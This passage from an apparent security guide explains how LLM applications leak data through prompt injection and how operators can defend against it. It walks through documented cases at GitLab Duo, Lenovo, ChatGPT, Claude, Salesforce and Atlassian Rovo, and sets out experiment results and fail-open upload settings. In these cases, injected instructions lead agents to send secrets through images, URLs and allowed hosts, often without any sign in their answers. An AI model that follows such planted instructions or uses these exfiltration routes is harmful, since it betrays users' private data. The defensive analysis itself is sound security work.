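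OWASP recommends a strict content security policy for model output, but a policy that controls only scripts still allows fake forms, misleading text and links to hostile sites. Scripts that the page already trusts can also do harm if they act on injected markup. The flaw in GitLab's Markdown renderer also bypassed the site's content security policy.

A sandboxed frame, which is an `iframe` with the `sandbox` attribute, suits previews and other content that needs its own layout. By default, it blocks scripts, forms and pop-ups. The browser also treats the content as coming from a separate, unnamed site, so the content cannot read the application's page or cookies. The frame can still load images and display false statements.

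Developers can lift the restrictions on a sandboxed `iframe` one at a time. If they allow both scripts and same-site access in a frame that shows content from the application's own address, a script inside the frame can remove the sandbox. The flaw in Open WebUI's view of an answer's sources also involved a frame, so an `iframe` does not by itself isolate a document.

The third option is to serve previews from a separate origin. An origin is the combination of scheme, host and port in a web address, and browsers stop scripts on one origin from reading pages on another. If the purchasing application serves uploads from a different domain with no login cookies, a script in a malicious SVG can run there but cannot read the rival quotations in the application. The script could still display a fake login page. If all previews share one origin, it might also read other previews that the buyer can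 open there. Giving each file its own origin, or adding a sandbox, prevents this.

### Streaming and the GitLab Duo flaw

Chat interfaces usually display an answer while the model is still writing it. The text arrives in chunks that can split a tag or a Markdown symbol. Chrome for Developers' *How LLMs stream responses* explains that a page therefore cannot convert each chunk separately. Checking each chunk separately is also unsafe because two harmless halves can join into a working tag. In guidance for Chrome's built-in AI features, Nalpas (2026) tells developers to sanitise all the text received so far at every update.

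The check also has to finish before the page displays the update, because deleting an image's tag does not undo a request the browser has already sent. TanStack's Markdown renderer reprocesses the accumulated answer at each update, escapes raw HTML by default and removes URLs that run scripts. Long answers therefore take more computation to display, but each version goes through the same rules as the finished one.

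GitLab Duo, an assistant for software developers, had a flaw of this kind. Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* (2025) describes how researchers hid instructions in code, comments and descriptions of proposed changes. Duo followed them and wrote raw HTML in its answer. The page converted the answer line by line as it arrived, before determining whether each line belonged to a code block, so it treated some tags as active HTML when it should have shown them as text.

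GitLab ran DOMPurify on Duo's answers, which stopped scripts. But DOMPurify let image, form and link tags through, as it does by default, and an image was enough to leak private source code. The fix stopped Duo from rendering tags such as images and forms that point outside gitlab.com. GitLab also reported that it had fixed the prompt injection.

A year earlier, joaxcar (2024) had reported a related problem to GitLab. GitLab's AI features read the original comments, while users saw sanitised versions. Sanitisation removed text inside a script tag from the page, but the text still reached the model, so an instruction placed there was harder for people to notice.

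### Lenovo's support chatbot

In August 2025, Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* reported that Lena, a customer-support assistant based on GPT-4, had a flaw that allowed scripts to run. The researchers typed a 400-character prompt that asked for a laptop's specifications, requested the answer in HTML and described an image to include at the end. The image's address did not exist, so its error handler ran and sent the viewer's session cookies to a server the researchers controlled.

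Lenovo's server saved the answer in the chat history. When the researchers asked to speak to a human, the support agent's browser loaded the conversation and ran the script. With the agent's cookie, an attacker could have logged in to the support system without a password. The attack needed no document, but a hostile file could cause the same problem if a chatbot repeated the file's markup in a saved conversation.

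The failure was displaying the stored answer as HTML without removing the script. Cybernews recommended sanitising answers and adding a strict content security policy. Lenovo confirmed the vulnerability and said it had taken corrective action, but did not describe the change. Marking the session cookie as unreadable to scripts would have stopped this theft, though a script could still have acted within the agent's session.

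The OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025) classifies one report of the flaw as a hazard because that report gave no evidence of a breach. Cybernews also said an attacker might have been able to run commands on Lenovo's systems, but its researchers did not test this.

### Open WebUI and the previews that developers missed

Open WebUI's developers had the right defence, DOMPurify, but did not apply it everywhere. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2731* (2026) counts 23 places where the interface inserted HTML into a page, only nine of which used DOMPurify. Another 11 had other protections of varying strength. The remaining three were previews of uploaded Office files, which the interface converted to HTML and inserted directly, so markup in a spreadsheet cell could run as script for every user who opened the preview.

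The developers had fixed the Excel preview in version 0.8.0, but a later change brought the flaw back. Version 0.9.3 fixed it again, along with the other Office previews. The advisory suggests routing all such HTML through one component that always sanitises it, so that reviewers can easily spot code that inserts HTML any other way.

Fixes for SVG images had a similar gap. The developers protected the profile pictures of users and webhooks (automated connections to other services), but Corgea reports that they forgot the pictures that represent models. By default, any user with permission to manage models could store a hostile SVG as a model's picture.

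Some of these flaws can also compromise the server. OSV's *GHSA-9f4f-jv96-8766* describes one in the part of Open WebUI that displays chat messages. An attack using it could spread through shared conversations. Administrators can add Python functions to the server. If an administrator opened a hostile conversation, a script in it could use the administrator's login to add a function that runs the attacker's code there.

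## Filtering what leaves the system

GitLab Duo's image leak needed no script because a web address can carry data as well as a destination. In `https://images.example/pump.png?size=large`, the browser uses the first part to find the server, then sends it the rest, including the words after the question mark. The server's owner can read the whole request in an access log. If an injected instruction makes the purchasing assistant write a rival's price in place of `large`, the owner learns the price as soon as the buyer's browser requests the image, even if no such image exists. Microsoft notes that attackers can also put the data in the path or in a subdomain, so checking only the words after the question mark is not enough.

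### The Google Drive demonstration

In August 2025, researchers demonstrated such a leak in ChatGPT, whose recently added "connectors" let it search a user's Google Drive and other accounts. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes an attack in which the user uploads a document containing an instruction in tiny white text and asks for a summary. The instruction makes ChatGPT search the user's Drive for API keys, which are passwords for programs, and write them into the address of an image. *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a press account in which the attacker shares the document to the user's Drive, so the user does not have to upload it.

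The first attempt failed because ChatGPT's page ran each image's address through a check called `url_safe` before displaying the image, and the check rejected the researchers' server. But it accepted images on Azure Blob Storage, Microsoft's file-hosting service. Azure customers can log every request for their files, including any text after the question mark in the address. The researchers stored an image there, and the keys appeared in their log.

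Three layers failed: the hidden text reached the model, the model followed it, and the address check accepted a host where the attacker could rent space. OpenAI has since changed the check to use the exact address instead of the host's reputation. The demonstration showed that the attack was possible, but the researchers did not measure how often it would succeed.

### The exits

An image is only one way out:

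| Exit | What sends the request | What the user must do after asking a question |
|---|---|---|
| Image in an answer | The user's browser | View the answer |
| Link in an answer | The user's browser | Click the link |
| Link preview | The chat service that displays the answer | Nothing |
| Redirect | Whatever opened the first address | Nothing more |
| Tool call | Usually the application's server | Nothing, unless the tool asks for approval |
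| Code sandbox | A program that the model wrote | Nothing, unless the sandbox asks for approval |

Link previews can leak data even if nobody clicks the link. Slack, Telegram and similar services fetch a link to show its title and a picture. PromptArmor, an AI security firm, points out that this sends the same kind of request as a click, so an assistant that answers through such a service can leak data as soon as it posts a link. The software developer Willison (2024) reports that applications can fix this in Slack by turning off previews for the messages they post.

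A model's answer may also appear in places the application's developer did not consider. PromptArmor found that OpenAI's log viewer for developers displayed Markdown images from stored answers, so a company that blocked images in its own application could still leak data when a developer opened the log. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork had a similar problem in May 2026. It could email its user without approval, and the email could load external images when the user opened it. According to Willison, those images could leak download links that open the user's OneDrive files without a login.

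### Controls at each exit

A control can stop only the requests that pass through it. The buyer's browser requests images directly, so a firewall around the application's server does not affect those requests. A content security policy restricts the page, but not a tool that runs on the server. An application that sends requests from both the browser and the server therefore needs controls in both places.

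| Control | Who enforces it | What it breaks for users |
|---|---|---|
| Removing external images | The code that prepares the page | Pictures and charts hosted elsewhere |
| Image proxy | The application's server | Pictures from unlisted hosts |
| Domain allowlist | The browser, the tool or the network | Legitimate sites missing from the list |
| Fetching only known addresses | The tool that opens pages | New, private and personalised pages |
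| Scanning for secrets | A filter on requests and answers | Harmless text that resembles a secret |
| User confirmation | The application and the user | Uninterrupted work |
| Network block | The firewall or sandbox | Web research and software downloads |

Removing external images makes the purchasing assistant only slightly less useful. Microsoft calls this kind of control deterministic, meaning it guarantees that a particular attack will fail, whatever the model writes. After the researcher Johann Rehberger reported a leak through Markdown images, Microsoft blocked the technique and took similar steps against certain untrusted links. The guarantee covers only the blocked route, so an injection may still leak data by another route.

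If users need pictures, an image proxy can fetch them. Chi's *Data exfiltration via Markdown image tags* describes a design in which the page requests every picture from the application's own server. The server removes everything after the question mark in the picture's URL, fetches the picture only if its domain is approved, and passes it to the browser. The list of approved domains is essential because the proxy would otherwise contact the attacker's server with the data still in the URL's path. Removing the text after the question mark breaks some legitimate images, because certain hosts use it to set a size or grant access.

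### The Silent Egress experiment

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) compared controls on the model with controls on the network. Their agent used Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, and automatically previewed any web page the user mentioned. The user always asked for a summary. The prompt contained a secret, and the agent had a tool for making web requests. The page contained instructions for the agent to send the secret to a server the researchers controlled.

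The researchers put the instruction in the page's title, description tag, body or link text. The page loaded directly or through redirects, and the instruction asked for the secret whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for 480 runs.

The server received a request in 423 runs (88%). In 95% of these, the agent's written answer gave no sign of the leak, so checking only the answers would have missed those leaks. In 120 control runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the server.

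Lan and colleagues then tested defences against the version with the instruction in the body of the page, again with 30 runs each:

| Defence | Agent attempted a request | Request reached the server |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Markers around the page text | 100% | 100% |
| Hardened system prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Markers and hardened prompt | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
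| Rules for suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Keyword filter | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking text | 0% | 0% |

The hardened prompt told the model to treat web content as data and to follow only the user's instructions, but the agent still sent a request in 20 of 30 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about half to four fifths, and although there were three fewer leaks when markers were added, that difference could be chance. Success also depends on how the attack is worded, and Rahman and Kim estimate that an attacker who tries three wordings of a technique known to work will succeed about 96% of the time.

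The allowlist result does not depend on the model or the number of runs, because the attacker's domain was not on the list and the tool blocked every request to it. The result confirms that the filter worked as designed, but the experiment did not test an attacker who uses a permitted domain.

The other zeros are less convincing. The rules for suspicious addresses blocked paths containing "collect", a word in the address that the test attacks used. With the two content filters, the agent attempted far fewer requests, although a filter that acts after the model has written an address should not change what the model writes. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking text when a filter is monitoring it, but they do not explain how the model would detect the filter.

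The conditions also favoured the attacker. The secret was already in the prompt, the system prompt was minimal and the model was small, so the 88% is not an estimate for current products. However, the attacks were simple and not designed to evade the defences.

### Scanning for secrets and asking the user

A secret scanner looks for known patterns, such as the usual form of an API key, or for text that looks random. It is useful for passwords and keys but not for a rival's price, which has no distinctive pattern. A scanner that blocked every number in the private quotations would also block the comparison the buyer asked for.

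Attackers can also split a secret so that no single request contains a recognisable part of it. In the Silent Egress experiment, splitting made the attack less reliable. Requests reached the server in 60% to 90% of runs, depending on the setup, compared with at least 96.7% when the agent sent the secret whole. Lan and colleagues report that sensitive data appeared in the first request in 26.3% of the split attacks. This figure is uncertain because they give 15.8% for the first three requests together, and by their definition the share cannot fall as they count more requests. To detect split secrets, a scanner would have to compare requests across the whole session.

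Data can leave the system hidden in an answer that looks normal. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) lists places where it could be hidden, including invisible characters, extra spaces, the order of data fields and the choice between synonyms. Metere's monitor rewrites outgoing text in a standard form and estimates how much hidden data could remain. For example, a Base64 string of $n$ characters can hold at most $6n$ bits. The monitor subtracts each estimate from a budget for the destination, and delays or blocks suspicious messages when the budget runs out.

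In Metere's own tests with 15 hiding methods, the monitor removed all the measurable hidden data except what the average brightness of images could carry. However, some rewriting stages replace words with synonyms or rephrase whole sentences, which could change the meaning of a quoted warranty clause.

OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes Safe Url, which detects when an assistant is about to send a third party information it learned in the conversation. The application then either shows the user the data and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the assistant to find another way to proceed.

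A buyer would probably notice a rival's price in such a warning, but not if the model had encoded it. Lan and colleagues doubt that users can judge a request that looks like a routine technical check, and note that making users approve every request would remove much of the benefit of automation. Microsoft asks for consent where it cannot sufficiently detect or block a harmful action. For instance, Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to approve and send it.

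### Permitted services that pass data on

An allowlist is safe only if attackers cannot read the requests sent to the permitted domains. The Google Drive demonstration broke that assumption with rented storage, and Willison has collected several similar cases:

- **Salesforce Agentforce, September 2025.** The list of permitted image hosts still included a domain that had expired. Researchers registered it and received customer data. Salesforce corrected the list and stopped its agent from generating links to untrusted domains.
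- **Google Antigravity, November 2025.** The default list for this coding tool's browser included webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and read the requests sent to it.
- **Superhuman, January 2026.** This email assistant allowed images from docs.google.com. Google Forms uses the same domain and can save data from a web address, so the attacker could collect private emails in a form. Superhuman issued a fix.
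- **Claude Cowork, January 2026.** The agent could reach Anthropic's own programming interface. An injected instruction supplied the attacker's API key, and the agent uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account.

The Cowork attack would work even if the allowlist contained only the vendor's own domain, because a domain check does not distinguish the user's account from the attacker's. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes the same route out of Claude's code sandbox. To block this route, the network filter would also have to check which account each request uses.

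Many sites have pages that redirect visitors to another address, and a filter that checks only the first domain will miss the final destination. Oasis Security's *Claude.ai Prompt Injection to Data Exfiltration* reports an attack chain that combined an upload through Anthropic's interface with an open redirect on claude.com. A tool that follows redirects therefore has to check each new address before requesting it.

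### Fetching only known addresses

A stricter rule is to check whether the whole address existed before the conversation. If it did, the model cannot have written the user's data into it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes how ChatGPT applies this idea. A crawler with no access to conversations or accounts builds an index of public addresses. ChatGPT can automatically open an address that exactly matches an entry in the index. If there is no match, it looks for another source or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

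OpenAI chose this rule over a list of trusted sites partly because a link to a trusted site can redirect elsewhere. It also argues that a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them. The rule can still interrupt users who want a new page or a private document that the crawler has not visited.

OpenAI took a long time to reach this design. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* recounts that its author reported the image leak in early 2023. Microsoft had the same problem in Bing Chat and blocked most images there in May 2023. OpenAI introduced `url_safe` that December, but its Mac and iPhone apps lacked the check. Researchers also found ways around it until OpenAI strengthened it around August 2025.

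Anthropic uses a related rule for Claude's web-fetch tool. When the tool appeared, Willison (2025) reported that it accepts addresses already in the conversation, such as those in the user's message or in earlier search and fetch results, but refuses addresses that Claude has composed. Willison pointed out that this rule is weaker when developers paste untrusted documents into what the software treats as the user's message, as they often do. In the purchasing assistant, every address in the supplier's quotation might then count as supplied by the buyer. Developers can also restrict the tool to chosen domains.

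Allowing links from fetched pages was a serious flaw in the Claude chat application. Willison (2026) described an attack in which Ayush Paul built a site whose pages linked to further pages, one for each letter, and told Claude to spell out the user's name by following the links. Each address was already on a page that Claude had fetched, so the tool allowed it. The site's log recorded the letters in order. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer.

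Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and paid no reward. It fixed the flaw by preventing the tool from following links on the pages it fetches. This makes research less convenient, because Claude can no longer open a source linked in an article unless the address also appears in a search result or the user supplies it.

### Atlassian Rovo

Rovo is an assistant for Atlassian's workplace products, including the project tracker Jira and the document system Confluence. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack in which a user uploads a guide containing a hidden instruction and asks Rovo to organize some Jira tickets. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence, adds what it finds to the attacker's web address and opens the address without asking for approval. If the user returns to the chat later, the chat shows suggested ticket changes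 and no sign of the leak.

The defence failed at the tool that opens web addresses, which did not check whether Rovo had composed the address itself. Administrators could turn off web search for the whole organization, but PromptArmor found that this left the tool for opening addresses active. Rovo also displayed Markdown images, a possible second way for data to leave, though PromptArmor did not demonstrate a full attack using them.

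PromptArmor reported the problem to Atlassian on 23 May 2026. Atlassian thanked the firm and assigned a case number but, by PromptArmor's account, did not answer later messages. PromptArmor published its findings on 5 August, when the attack still worked. The Hacker News (2026) found no update to the report by 8 August and noted that no other source had confirmed the web-search bypass. It suggested that customers limit which apps and groups can use Rovo, and reduce the data available to it.

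Atlassian did fix a separate flaw in which one click on a link to Rovo could run an attacker's instructions contained in the link. The security firm Varonis described that attack. *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)*, the public record by loacker, lists the flaw as resolved, with a $6,000 reward. Atlassian deployed the fix on 8 July. Neither disclosure indicates whether the fix affected the attack through uploaded files, and neither reports any use of these techniques against a real organization.

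### How much a choice of addresses can reveal

Even if a tool opens only known addresses, its choice among them can carry information. Suppose it can request any of $N$ addresses, and the attacker can see which one it requests. One request picks one of $N$ possibilities, so it can carry at most $\log_2 N$ bits. There are $N^k$ possible sequences of $k$ requests, so the limit for the whole sequence is

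$$\log_2(N^k)=k\log_2 N\text{ bits}.$$

With 1,000 addresses, each request can carry about 9.97 bits. Two requests have $1{,}000^2=1{,}000{,}000$ possible sequences, one for each six-digit code from 000000 to 999999. The attacker could number the addresses from 000 to 999 and have the model request the address matching the first three digits of a code, then the address matching the last three. The attacker could learn any rival bid below £1 million, to the nearest pound, in the same way.

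The calculation assumes that the attacker sees the requests in order and that the tool can repeat an address. If the order is lost, 1,000 addresses give only 500,500 distinguishable pairs, about half the number needed for six-digit codes. Embrace The Red proposes preventing repeat visits within a session. This hardly helps with two requests among 1,000 addresses, because 999,000 ordered pairs remain, but it helps more when there are few addresses. With one address for each letter and digit, for example, the model could no longer spell a name with a repeated letter.

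The formula also leaves out other signals that can carry information, such as the timing of requests or the decision to make no request. Metere concludes that a filter can never rule out a leak of one bit, and aims instead to make leaks too slow to be useful.

The rule still makes large thefts much harder. A made-up address with 2,000 Base64 characters can carry 12,000 bits in one request. If an attacker can only choose among 1,000 known addresses, sending that much would take more than 1,200 requests. An operator can also limit the number of requests per session, but short secrets can still leak. Ten requests could carry nearly 100 bits, enough for a random 19-character password of lower-case letters and digits.

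An attacker can use this channel without asking the model to encode anything. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) led web agents to pages offering links on different topics and recorded which link each agent chose. A choice among four links carries at most two bits. In one test, the agent made a detectable request in 98.7% of trials, and the researchers correctly inferred the relevant topic in 93.8% of those trials.

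They then built a system that offers an agent links to increasingly specific topics and combines the agent's choices. Across four agents and three models, it reconstructed the concepts in 500 private questions with an average F1 score of 0.89 (1 would be perfect), using about 6.5 rounds of links per question. Four defences, including spotlighting, changed the score by less than 0.03. The method reveals what a user is asking about, but not the text of private files. A supplier might learn that the buyer is worried about late delivery, but would not see the rival quotations.

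In Liang and colleagues' own defence, the application downloads a fixed number of pages, selected without using the private context, and the agent chooses among the saved copies. This reduced F1 from 0.89 to 0.39 without extra model calls, but the application may download pages that the agent does not need. The purchasing assistant can avoid this trade-off if it only compares files that the buyer has already uploaded, because its operator can then block web access completely.

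## Upload presets and what they do when a check fails

An operator who blocks web access for the purchasing assistant still has to decide how it handles uploaded files. An upload preset is a named group of settings for this. It usually covers the accepted file types, a size limit, the checks to run, their thresholds and what happens when a check finds a problem. It should also include a setting for whether the application admits a file when a check breaks or times out, though some products keep that setting elsewhere.

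### What a preset contains

Products do not share a standard set of names or contents. Pompelmi, an open-source upload scanner for Node.js applications, offered five "policy packs" in early 2026:

| Pack | Accepted files | Size limit |
|---|---|---|
| `documents-only` | PDF, Word, Excel, PowerPoint, CSV, plain text, Markdown | 25 MB |
| `images-only` | JPEG, PNG, GIF, WebP, AVIF, TIFF | 10 MB |
| `strict-public-upload` | JPEG, PNG, WebP, PDF | 5 MB |
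| `conservative-default` | ZIP, images, PDF, CSV, DOCX, XLSX | 10 MB |
| `archives` | ZIP, tar, gz, 7z, RAR | 100 MB |

The image pack leaves out SVG, which can contain scripts. The strict pack would suit a public form but would reject a supplier's price spreadsheet. Pompelmi's scanner also checks whether a file's contents match its claimed type, and looks for archive bombs (small archives that expand enormously) and PDFs with suspicious actions. None of its listed checks looks for instructions to a language model, so even the strict pack could accept a PDF quotation with a hidden sentence addressed to the assistant.

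Choosing a pack did not determine what happened when the scanner failed. The example in Pompelmi's *Document upload security* selects the document pack and sets a separate option, `failClosed`, to block uploads on errors and timeouts. A developer who chose a pack based on its name and omitted that option would have had to look up the default.

By April 2026 Pompelmi had become a wrapper around the antivirus program ClamAV, and its later documentation lists no packs. An operator should record a preset's settings along with its name, because an upgrade can change or remove them.

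NeuralTrust sells a document analyser for language-model applications. It extracts a file's text, using OCR where necessary, and looks for personal data and injected instructions. The operator sets one of four sensitivity levels and chooses whether a finding leads to a log entry or a block. The analyser can also mask personal data. By default, it rejects files over 50 MB before trying to read them.

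CKEditor, a text editor with AI features, has separate settings for uploaded files, fetched web pages and chat messages. CKEditor's *Guardrails* says that, by default, a check on an upload can take up to five seconds and read up to 30,000 characters. If the text is longer, the check reads evenly spaced excerpts that add up to the character limit. A 300,000-character text file could therefore pass after the check had read only a tenth of it. The character limit does not apply to PDFs and images, which CKEditor sends whole to the checking model.

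The size limit in a preset should match what the checks can read. According to Fortinet, versions of its FortiWeb web firewall before 8.0.0 let through files too large for the antivirus scanner's buffer without scanning them. The firewall now scans the part that fits, and an operator who wants to block the whole file has to set a separate length limit.

### Fail-safe defaults

Fail-secure settings follow the principle of "fail-safe defaults", which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder recommended in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, a system refuses access unless a rule grants it. They reasoned that a mistake in such a system will usually cause a refusal, which people notice quickly. If a system instead grants access by default, a mistake will usually let someone in and may go unnoticed.

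Pompelmi's later documentation contains examples of both designs. The scanner returns `Clean`, `Malicious` or `ScanError`. In the copy on Project Awesome's *pompelmi* page, an example for the web framework Fastify rejects every result other than `Clean`. The basic example raises an error only for `Malicious`. If the result is `ScanError`, it prints a warning that the file is untrusted and continues.

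The difference matters because a sender can cause a scan error on purpose. Socket's *pompelmi* lists encrypted archives among the causes and advises developers to treat such files as untrusted. If a developer copied the basic example and added code to store the file after it, a supplier could get an archive past the scanner by password-protecting it.

Mend's *Error handling* uses "fail-safe" for a default that lets a request continue after a check has crashed, which is the opposite of what Saltzer and Schroeder meant by the term. It calls the stricter setting "fail-secure". Because these labels can mislead, operators have to read what each setting does.

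### A finding, a broken check and a missing check

Settings for failure often blur three different events:

| Event | Example with the quotation | What decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A check finds something | The detector gives the text a high score | The action for findings, such as block, clean or log |
| A check breaks | The detector times out | The fail-open or fail-secure setting |
| A check never runs | The upload route does not call the detector | Often nothing |

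A preset that blocks flagged quotations can still let one through if the detector crashes before it finishes checking, because the "block" setting applies only to findings. Mend records a crashed check as a failed execution, not a violation, so an application that looks only for violations will miss it.

Distinct error codes make it easier to tell forbidden content from a failed check. MuleSoft's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails Policy* describes an add-on for a gateway, the software that passes requests between an application and a model. The add-on returns code 403 when it finds forbidden content and 503 when the checking service fails. A sudden rise in 503 errors points to an outage, while a rise in 403 errors could mean more attacks or an over-sensitive rule.

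Cisco AI Defense's *Fail modes* describes three controls in its DefenseClaw software that all use the terms "fail open" and "fail closed". The first covers invalid responses from the gateway, the second covers a gateway that does not respond, and the third overrides the first for a single command-line session. The first two fail open by default, so an operator who sets only the first control to fail closed will still let content through when the gateway does not respond.

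### What products do by default

LiteLLM is a gateway that connects applications to models from many companies. Its *Prompt Security* describes an integration that sends attached files to an outside service for sanitisation and waits up to 30 seconds. If the service has not finished by then, LiteLLM logs the timeout and forwards the unsanitised file to the model. The documentation says this default prioritises availability. Changing one setting makes LiteLLM reject the file with a timeout error instead.

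LiteLLM is much stricter when the service finishes examining a file. By default, it rejects the request if the service returns a modified version of the file, because the returned content may be extracted text that cannot replace the file. The default settings therefore block a quotation that the service has cleaned but let the model receive one that the service never finished examining.

CKEditor's checks are off until an operator enables them. Once enabled, they reject flagged content by default, but they let content through if the check times out, the checking model returns an error, or no suitable model is available. CKEditor says so and advises operators to set an alert on the log entry, which is the only record that the check did not run.

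MuleSoft and Google Cloud chose the opposite default. MuleSoft's policy blocks the request if Amazon's checking service fails or does not answer within five seconds. Google Cloud's *Guardrail.Types.LlmPromptSecurity* describes a check that uses a language model to look for unsafe input in a conversation. By default, the check blocks if that model returns an error, but if a developer supplies a custom policy, the software uses that policy's error setting instead. Both products check conversations, not uploaded files, so they could not replace the checks in LiteLLM or CKEditor.

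Two other products have switched from failing open to blocking. Acteon's *LLM Guardrails* describes a gateway that uses a language model to approve actions such as sending a message. Up to version 0.1, the gateway let the action proceed if the model failed. Its developers changed the default because people who turn on a safety check expect it to block anything it could not examine. API7's *Guardrail Behavior* records the same change in version 0.11.0 of the company's gateway, AISIX.

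| Product | After a finding | After a broken check |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM with Prompt Security | Rejects the request | Forwards the original file after a timeout |
| CKEditor, once enabled | Rejects the content | Lets the content through |
| MuleSoft | Blocks | Blocks |
| Google Cloud | Blocks | Blocks |
| Acteon | Blocks or sends for review | Blocks |
| AISIX | Blocks | Blocks |

Defaults can also change the behaviour of an existing installation. AISIX used to ignore the `fail_open` setting on its keyword and personal-data rules, because these rules run inside the gateway and cannot lose contact with an outside service. Newer versions apply the setting when the gateway cannot read a request. If an operator turned it on when it had no effect, an upgrade will let unreadable requests past those rules. Operators should set the failure behaviour explicitly and test it again after each upgrade.

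### Checks that never run

A fail-secure setting takes effect only if the application tries to run the check. *Guardrail Behavior*, as it stood in November 2026, describes how AISIX applied no checks to the routes that upload, list, download and delete files. Even if an operator attached a fail-secure check to the whole environment, a file would pass through unchanged, although the same text in a chat message could trigger a block.

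This gap was not visible in the usage records, because the fields for check results were empty and nothing marked a check as missing. API7 told operators to screen files before they reach the gateway. For the purchasing assistant, that means the upload form has to run its own checks on the quotation before passing it on.

A check can also fail to run because of how an operator has attached it. *Guardrail Policy Behavior*, API7's later documentation, explains that a check with no "attachment" to a model, team or other target is valid but inspects nothing, and that the gateway logs a single warning. If an application sends a request to a group of models, AISIX runs the checks attached to the group and skips those attached only to the model that answers.

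Waxell's *Prompt Injection Guard Policy* describes a product whose classifier mode reports no hits if the operator hasn't connected a classifier, which can look the same as a clean result. The product also scans retrieved documents for injections, but only if the agent places them in a particular field.

Similarly, a developer who adds one phrase to Waxell's blocked-phrases setting replaces the entire built-in list instead of extending it. In CKEditor, if an operator replaces the default models without naming one for each content check, any check left without a model lets everything through and logs a warning each time.

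Software can also drop a rule and keep running. A sanitiser for the Zeph agent (Andrei G, 2026, *zeph_sanitizer/lib.rs*) compiles a list of search patterns when the program starts. If a pattern contains a mistake, the program logs an error and continues without it. The other patterns still work, so a quick test might not reveal the loss. According to *AISIX 1.0.0*, API7's gateway now has a status page that lists rules it could not build.

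When Zeph's classifier times out or returns an error, the program uses the search patterns instead, a fallback between failing open and failing closed. This is better than no check, but during an outage the polite line in the quotation would probably pass, even if the classifier would have caught it.

Even a working check gives no protection in monitor-only mode, where it records findings but lets the content through. Zeph's classifier starts in a mode that only warns. AISIX and CKEditor recommend a period of monitoring so that operators can find false alarms before they start blocking. The risk is that operators never switch to blocking. A preset could include an end date for monitoring, after which the application reports an error until someone decides whether to start blocking.

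MuleSoft's policy does not check streamed answers, even with its fail-secure setting on. A chat interface that streams its answers could therefore show users unchecked text even if the operator has configured the policy correctly.

A harmless test file can expose many of these gaps. Antivirus products have long used one, EICAR, which scanners treat as malware although it does nothing. An operator could prepare a similar document with an obvious but harmless injection and send it through every upload route. If it is not flagged, a check is missing or too weak. The operator should then switch off each check in turn and confirm that an ordinary file does not get through. For this purpose, Acteon includes a test component that always fails.

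### The cost of blocking when checks fail

Fail-secure settings hold up legitimate files. Suppose a preset requires three checks, each of which fails on 0.5% of uploads, and the failures are independent. The chance that at least one check fails is

$$1-(1-0.005)^3\approx 0.0149,$$

or about 149 files in every 10,000. A fail-secure preset holds all 149. A fail-open preset admits them incompletely checked. If a reviewer needs three minutes for each held file, the fail-secure preset costs about seven and a half hours of work per 10,000 uploads.

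The independence assumption has only a modest effect on the total number of files held. The preset holds 50 files per 10,000 if all three checks depend on the same service and always fail together, and 150 if they never fail on the same file. Dependence has more effect on when files are held. Downtime of 0.5% a year is about 44 hours, and a single outage of that length in a shared service would stop every upload for nearly two days.

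If checks fail at random, failing open seems a good trade-off. About 1.5% of malicious files would meet a failed check by chance. If one upload in 10,000 is malicious, as assumed earlier, that is one such file in every 670,000 uploads. Nearly all of those files would still face the other two checks. An operator could reasonably question whether this risk justifies holding about 10,000 files over the same number of uploads.

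### When an attacker can cause the failure

If the attacker can make a check fail, the chance that it fails on a malicious file rises from 1.5% towards 100%. With a fail-open preset, malicious files that get in without a complete check could then go from one in 670,000 uploads to one in 10,000, a 67-fold increase.

An attacker can make a check fail in several ways. Acteon lists very large inputs and injected text that makes the checking model reason at length. Uploads allow others, such as a password-protected archive or a PDF with enough pages to use up the time limit. Some useful checks are slow even on normal files. PhantomLint took 68 seconds per conference paper. Under LiteLLM's 30-second limit, a check that slow would time out, and a fail-open preset would admit every paper without its result.

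The attack would barely change the averages. In the example, incomplete checks would rise from about 149 to 150 per 10,000 uploads. Acteon advises operators to watch for errors before denials, because a check that fails open under attack may deny no more than usual. The advice is sound, but the suggested alert triggers at 0.1 errors per second over five minutes, or about 30 errors. It would catch an outage or a flood of hostile requests but miss a single quotation designed to time out. To find that quotation, the application has to record which checks each file completed.

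A circuit breaker, a safety feature that stops an application from repeatedly calling a failed service, can make things worse. cdot65's *Circuit Breaker* describes one for an outside scanning service, with a sample setting of five consecutive failures. After five failures, the software stops scanning for a while and returns an "allow" result itself. If an attacker can cause those failures, their next file can get through without being designed to evade the scanner, and everyone else's files also go unscanned during that time.

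### A strict preset for the purchasing assistant

A strict preset for quotations could use four outcomes. The application accepts a file, cleans it and uses the cleaned copy, places it in quarantine for review, or rejects it. The limits in this example are illustrative:

| Check | Passes if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| File type, judged by contents | PDF, DOCX or XLSX | Reject |
| Size | At most 10 MB and 80 pages | Reject |
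| Malware scan | The scanner reports a clean file | Reject |
| Hidden text, comments and invisible characters, apart from a scan's text layer | None present | Clean |
| Cleaned text compared with the rendered page | The two agree | Quarantine |
| Injection detector | The score is below the threshold | Quarantine |

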